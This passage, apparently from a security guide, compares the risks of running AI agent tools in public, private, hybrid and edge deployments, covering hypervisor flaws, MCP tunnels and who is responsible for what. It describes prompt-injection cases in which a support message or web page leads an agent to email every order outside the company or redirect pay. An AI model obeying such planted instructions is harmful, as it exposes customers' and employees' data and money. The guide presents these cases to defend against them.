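| Compromised cloud operator | Administrators and intruders can't read the records through the host's software | Physical attacks, timing information and refusal to run the tool |

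Memory encryption also protects the hospital from other tenants. An attacker could use a KVM flaw such as Januscape to take control of the host, but the hospital's memory there would still be encrypted.

Protecting against prompt injection and overreach requires limits on the agent itself. The hospital could give the agent read-only access to one patient's record at a time and block every connection it doesn't need to write a summary. Doctors also need a way to reach the records when the tool is unavailable, because the cloud operator can stop a confidential virtual machine as easily as any other.

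## How do the risks differ between public, private, hybrid and edge deployments?

In a public cloud, a tool shares infrastructure with other customers' workloads, but the provider patches the hosts. A private cloud has no outside customers, so its owner avoids that exposure but has to do the patching. A hybrid deployment connects a cloud to an internal network, and an agent in the cloud can use that connection to get into the network. Edge deployments run on devices in shops, factories and vehicles, which adds the risks of physical access and late updates. In all four, an agent can still misuse permissions it already has.

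The table describes typical arrangements, although individual products vary.

| Deployment | Who shares the hardware | Who patches the host's kernel | Who holds the credentials | Who can see the data | What one compromise can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared public cloud | Unknown customers | The provider | The tool's operator, often through the provider's identity service | The customer, the tool's operator and the cloud provider | Every tenant on the host |
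| Dedicated host in a public cloud | Only the customer's own workloads | The provider, or the customer on a bare server | The same as in a shared public cloud | The same as in a shared public cloud | The customer's workloads on that host |
| Private cloud | The organisation's departments | The organisation or its contractor | The organisation | Its administrators, plus any outside model provider | Every department, if an attacker takes the management server |
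| Hybrid | Strangers on the cloud side, departments on the private side | Each side's operator | Both sides | Both sides see what crosses the connector | Any internal system the connector can reach |
| Edge network | Unknown customers, sometimes in one process | The provider | The provider, often at many sites | The customer and the provider | Every tenant in the process or on the host |
| Edge device | Usually nobody else | The device's owner or maker | The device itself | The owner, and anyone who breaks into the device | The device and whatever its credentials open |

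### Shared and dedicated hosts

In November 2026, researchers at Terra Security read roughly 127 GB of a host's memory from inside their own virtual machine at DigitalOcean, a public cloud provider. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) notes that a shared server's memory can include that of other customers' virtual machines.

The flaw was in KVM's support for nested virtualisation on AMD processors. When a reset signal stopped the inner virtual machine, KVM kept a pointer to a page of memory that the kernel had already freed. Once the kernel reused that page, the guest could fill it with its own page-table entries, and the processor followed them to any part of the host's memory. The researchers also changed a host's kernel memory, but only on their own server.

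KVM's maintainers merged a fix on 2 November, but fixed kernels didn't ship until 17 November, the day before Terra published its analysis. DigitalOcean had received the report through its bounty programme. By 19 November, it had patched its fleet and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Companies with their own AMD hosts had to install the new kernel or turn off nested virtualisation themselves. Many of the providers that Terra surveyed had never turned on nested virtualisation for AMD, so the flaw didn't affect them.

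On a dedicated host, the same flaw would have exposed the retailer's own workloads but no other customer's. The attack on Microsoft Copilot's sandbox was limited in the same way, because Azure had put no other tenant on the node that Ori Lahav took over. But if the retailer rents a bare server and installs its own hypervisor, it also becomes responsible for patching that hypervisor.

A private network connection does not provide a private machine. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes tenants of shared agent services whose traffic must stay inside a private network for regulatory reasons. AWS can enforce this restriction, but doing so doesn't change who shares the processor.

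### Private clouds

A private cloud has no outside customers, but its internal tenants still need protection from each other. For example, a retailer's marketing team should not be able to read payroll data from its sandbox. Prompt injection can also bring in an outsider's instructions. If the marketing team's agent reads a hostile web page and follows its instructions, the resulting script runs on the same hosts as payroll.

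Cozystack is software for building a cloud on an organisation's own servers. Its *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) explains that Januscape, a vulnerability that let a guest escape to its host, mattered to Cozystack users because their tenants' Kubernetes nodes are virtual machines.

Cozystack's users also had to wait for the fix. Linux developers released corrected kernels on 4 July 2026, two days before the public disclosure. But Cozystack runs on Talos Linux, which operators update by installing a whole system image. According to Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026), no Talos image had a corrected kernel when a working exploit became public. Until one appeared, operators could only turn off nested virtualisation.

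OVHcloud, a large public provider, patched its entire KVM fleet of tens of thousands of machines in a week (Levrard, 2026, *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*). Responsibility was more divided at the University of Michigan, which promised prompt patches for centrally managed servers and told people who ran KVM on their own machines to fix those themselves (University of Michigan, *Januscape Linux flaw*).

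These cases don't prove that private clouds are slower to patch on average, and AlmaLinux 9 users had a fix for Januscape within three days. But a private operator needs its own staff to notice a warning, test the update and restart the hosts. A small team may take longer than a provider that does this work for thousands of customers.

The server that manages a private cloud is also an attractive target. Many private clouds use VMware's vCenter to control their virtual machines. On 29 July 2026, VMware's owner, Broadcom, disclosed a flaw that let anyone with network access to vCenter run code on it without logging in. *vCenter Flaw Exploited Just Five Days After Disclosure* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Quirso counted 361 victims' internet addresses in 47 countries, about 95 per cent of which had appeared by 5 August. An operator who took a week to patch vCenter, as OVHcloud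 took to patch Januscape, could therefore have been too late.

Immediate patching wouldn't have stopped a second campaign that year. A China-linked espionage group exploited another vCenter flaw before Broadcom released a fix, according to *Newly Patched VMware vCenter Flaw Exploited as Zero-Day by Chinese APT* (Kovacs, 2026). Google's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026) describes what the group did after breaking in. *Critical Xen Orchestra Flaws Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that an attacker gained administrator rights in Xen Orchestra, a non-VMware management program, and compromised the hosts it controlled.

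These attacks didn't target agent tools, but if a sandbox can reach the management server, a hijacked agent has the network access needed to exploit the July flaw. The operator should put management servers on a network that no sandbox can reach.

### From a cloud agent to an internal database

Suppose the retailer keeps its orders in a database in its own building, while its agent runs on Anthropic's platform. These are two trust zones, areas of a network with different rules about whose requests to accept. The retailer joins them with the tunnel software in Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, and a call works like this:

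1. A program in the retailer's network opens an outbound connection to Cloudflare, which carries the traffic, and keeps it open.
2. The sales manager asks about an order, and Claude sends a request through that open connection.
3. A proxy in the retailer's network decrypts the request, finds the right MCP server and checks that its address is in a permitted range.
4. The MCP server checks the manager's access token and queries the database.
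5. The result travels back to Claude by the same route.

The retailer's firewall needs no opening for incoming connections, but requests from outside now reach an internal server over the outbound connection. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* explains that "outbound-only" describes the connection, "not the requests carried over it".

Suppose the agent also reads customers' support messages and can send email. One message tells it to look up every order and email the list to an outside address. The person who wrote the message can't connect to the database, but the agent can, and its request carries the manager's valid token. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) describe the same pattern in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, where one system supplies the instruction, another holds the data and a third can send it out. They warn that network isolation gives limited protection when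 an agent connects to several MCP servers.

A narrow connector limits which systems such an instruction can reach. By default, Anthropic's proxy accepts server addresses in the three standard private ranges, which contain about 17.9 million addresses. However, it forwards requests only along routes the customer has set up. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends allowing only the smallest ranges that cover the servers. It also recommends OAuth on every server, because the tunnel carries requests but doesn't log in to the server.

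OpenAI offers a similar product, *Secure MCP Tunnel*, in which a program inside the customer's network collects waiting requests from OpenAI and passes them to a private MCP server. The program can also reach other internal services, but only those the customer has registered by name, and callers can't choose a different host. *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public* (Kurylenko, 2026) contrasts this with a virtual private network (VPN), which gives much broader access.

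Kurylenko is right to prefer the narrower path, but it still exposes every order if the MCP server at the end accepts any database query. That server should offer only specific operations and keep its own log of each request.

The connector's credentials need protection too. Anthropic warns that someone with the tunnel's token and one of its private keys could impersonate the proxy and read requests, including users' access tokens. Cloudflare can see when requests are sent and how much data they carry, but it can't read them.

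A hybrid deployment can also put the sandbox inside the company and leave the model outside, an option Anthropic introduced in May 2026 in *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic so that the model can decide what to do next. If a script prints ten salaries, for example, those salaries leave the company. This qualifies Anthropic's statement, reported by The Decoder, that files and repositories never leave the company's environment.

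Anthropic's "self-hosted" option also includes sandboxes at Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. A company that chooses one of these may still share hardware with the provider's other customers.

### Edge networks and edge devices

A content-delivery network runs customers' programs in its own data centres, close to the programs' users. The risks are similar to those of a shared public cloud, but the separation between customers can be weaker. Cloudflare Workers, for example, runs many customers' V8 isolates in one process, and researchers have extracted a login token across the boundary between isolates. However, the provider patches every data centre itself.

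Edge networks also host heavier tools. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes an arrangement in which the agent's loop runs at Anthropic while Cloudflare supplies the sandboxes, browser and outbound network controls. The same company may offer both isolates and stronger sandboxes, so a customer should ask what separates its tool from other customers' tools.

An edge device in a shop, factory or vehicle is usually not shared with other organisations, but strangers may be able to get to it physically. A thief who takes a shop's computer can search its disk for credentials. Disk encryption helps, but a computer that must restart without staff has to unlock its disk automatically. Each device should therefore have its own credentials, which give access only to that shop's records and which head office can cancel without affecting other devices.

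When connections are unreliable, operators have to choose between keeping a tool available and keeping it under control. If OpenAI's tunnel program loses its connection, requests fail until it reconnects, which is safe but leaves the shop without the tool. A tool that works offline has to rely on a saved copy of its access rules, so it may still accept an employee whose access head office cancelled that morning. The certificates that Anthropic's tunnel software creates also expire after 90 days, so a machine that stays disconnected for longer needs a new one.

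Offline devices also miss updates. If 97 per cent of a chain's 2,000 shop computers install a fix on the first night, 60 remain vulnerable, and those with the worst connections may stay that way for weeks.

Central monitoring may be missing too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, notes that no shared monitoring covers an openly available model on a machine without network supervision. The device's owner has to collect its logs and send them to head office whenever the device has a connection.

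A private link doesn't make a remote device trustworthy. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that CERT.PL, Poland's computer emergency team, had found that Russian-linked hackers entered a power plant's industrial network through a private APN. A private APN is a mobile-network gateway reserved for an organisation's own devices. The target was industrial equipment, but a factory might connect an agent tool over the same kind of link, so the tool should still require a login for each request.

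### Who is responsible for what

Providers generally take responsibility for the parts they run. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* makes AWS responsible for security "of the cloud" and the customer responsible for security "in the cloud". The customer's share depends on the service.

AWS runs AgentCore's tools in microVMs, and Anthropic hosts a code execution tool. Ansari's taxonomy, based on documents from AWS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, is therefore too broad in recording that only OpenAI offers its own sandbox for tools and that the other three leave sandboxing to their customers. Ansari's own entry for Google also lists limits on a hosted code execution service.

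The finding does hold for some products. Anthropic supplies only the definition of its Bash tool, and the customer has to provide the environment where commands run. Customers therefore need to check each tool separately, even among tools from the same company.

With self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic remains responsible for its sessions, its work queue and the separation of customers on its own platform. Anthropic's *Security model* for these sandboxes gives the customer the following jobs:

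- building and hardening the sandbox image, which Anthropic doesn't inspect
- restricting outbound network traffic
- storing and replacing the service key
- separating tools and users inside the sandbox
- keeping or deleting logs and conversation data

The service key lets its holder collect work from an environment's queue, so a stolen key could expose every user whose sessions go through that queue. Anthropic suggests a separate environment for each group that shouldn't share data. The customer also can't rely fully on a memory store marked read-only, because a script can change the sandbox's local copy and later tool calls in the same session may read the altered version.

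For MCP tunnels, Anthropic controls access to the tunnel and makes sure Claude contacts only the customer's own tunnels. The customer renews certificates, sets up logins on its MCP servers and limits what the proxy can reach. The customer must tell Anthropic about a suspected breach, but Anthropic's list of responsibilities doesn't include telling the customer about one, so a buyer should check whether the contract does.

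### Evidence a buyer can request

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the isolation design | What the provider says an attacker would have to defeat | Whether the running system matches the description |
| Patch dates for named flaws | How quickly the provider fixed those flaws on all its hosts | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Test results with their scope and date | What particular testers could and couldn't break in one version | Later versions and attackers with more time |
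| An independent audit | That an auditor checked the listed controls | The customer's own settings, and any control outside the audit |
| A duty to report incidents | That the provider must report a breach by a deadline | Breaches the provider doesn't detect |

The isolation description should specify which kernel handles the tool's system calls and whether customers share a host or a process. It should also specify whether guests can run their own virtual machines, since Januscape and the DigitalOcean flaw both depended on nested virtualisation.

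A provider's response dates for a few serious flaws are more useful than its average patch time. For Januscape, a buyer can ask when the provider learned of the flaw and when the last host received the fix. OVHcloud's account shows that a provider can publish this information without helping attackers. A provider that reports only when it began patching could still have vulnerable hosts months later.

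Test results should cover errors that expose one tenant's data to another, as well as escapes from the sandbox. With the provider's permission, a buyer with two accounts can check for some of these errors by planting records in one account and trying to read them from the other. A clean result covers only the paths the buyer tried.

The deadline for reporting an incident should start when the provider first suspects exposure. Asana took its MCP server offline on the day it found the bug but notified customers 12 days later. Even with that deadline, the absence of a report is weak evidence of safety. The Hacker News found no guidance for detecting past use of the DigitalOcean flaw, so a provider might have nothing to report even if someone had exploited it.

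### A public calculator

A tool that calculates a monthly payment from a loan amount and an interest rate belongs in a shared public cloud or on an edge network, because it needs no customer records and no credentials for other systems. An attacker who broke into it from a neighbouring workload would find little to steal, so a dedicated host would be a waste of money.

OpenAI's public documentation server is read-only, and OpenAI shows developers how to use it without a login or approval for each call. The calculator can work the same way, with a limit on requests so that one user can't overload it.

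The design depends on the tool running only fixed formulas. If the developer passes the user's text to Python to evaluate, the calculator becomes a code interpreter and needs a proper sandbox. The tool should also return only numbers, because a compromised calculator could use free text to send instructions to the agent. It shouldn't keep the figures people enter, which may include their salaries.

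### An agent that runs customers' code

Customers' code should run in a public cloud, in a new microVM for each session, on hosts used for nothing else. The provider should switch off nested virtualisation, block outbound traffic by default and keep its management credentials off those hosts. It should also be able to show that it patches the whole fleet within days.

A private cloud is a worse choice for running strangers' code because it would bring that code into the company's own network, close to its internal systems and management server. The company's staff would also have to keep up with every kernel flaw. A V8 isolate is too weak a barrier for a service that accepts any program.

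Most customers can share hosts. PwnEscape and the DigitalOcean flaw show that a microVM can fail, so a customer whose code handles medical records or valuable trade secrets should pay for a dedicated host. If that customer also distrusts the cloud operator, it can add confidential computing.

### An agent that changes payroll records

A hybrid deployment suits an agent that changes payroll records. The payroll database and its MCP server stay in the company's private network, while the model runs at an outside provider. The connector between them can reach only the MCP server, which uses the access token of the payroll officer who made the request. If the company can't patch its own servers promptly, it should put the database and MCP server on dedicated hosts in a public cloud.

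A payroll tool that many companies share would be cheaper than a private one, but a mistake in how it separates their accounts could let one company's agent change another company's salaries. Running the model privately, as well as the tool, would keep pay data away from the model's provider, and a company whose rules forbid sharing that data should do so. The agent could still enter a false bank account, and the company would have more servers to patch.

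The main danger is therefore a harmful change that the system accepts as genuine. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes how administrators test a server, including any tools that change data, before publishing it to the company. This testing doesn't cover each use of a tool, so the MCP server should only let the agent propose a change. A second employee then approves it in the payroll system, which shows the old and new account numbers directly from the database.

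The agent shouldn't read outside email or web pages while handling payroll, since either could contain a request to redirect someone's pay. The server can also require a manager's permission for more than five bank-account changes an hour. This limits how many employees' wages can be redirected if an approver stops reading the details.
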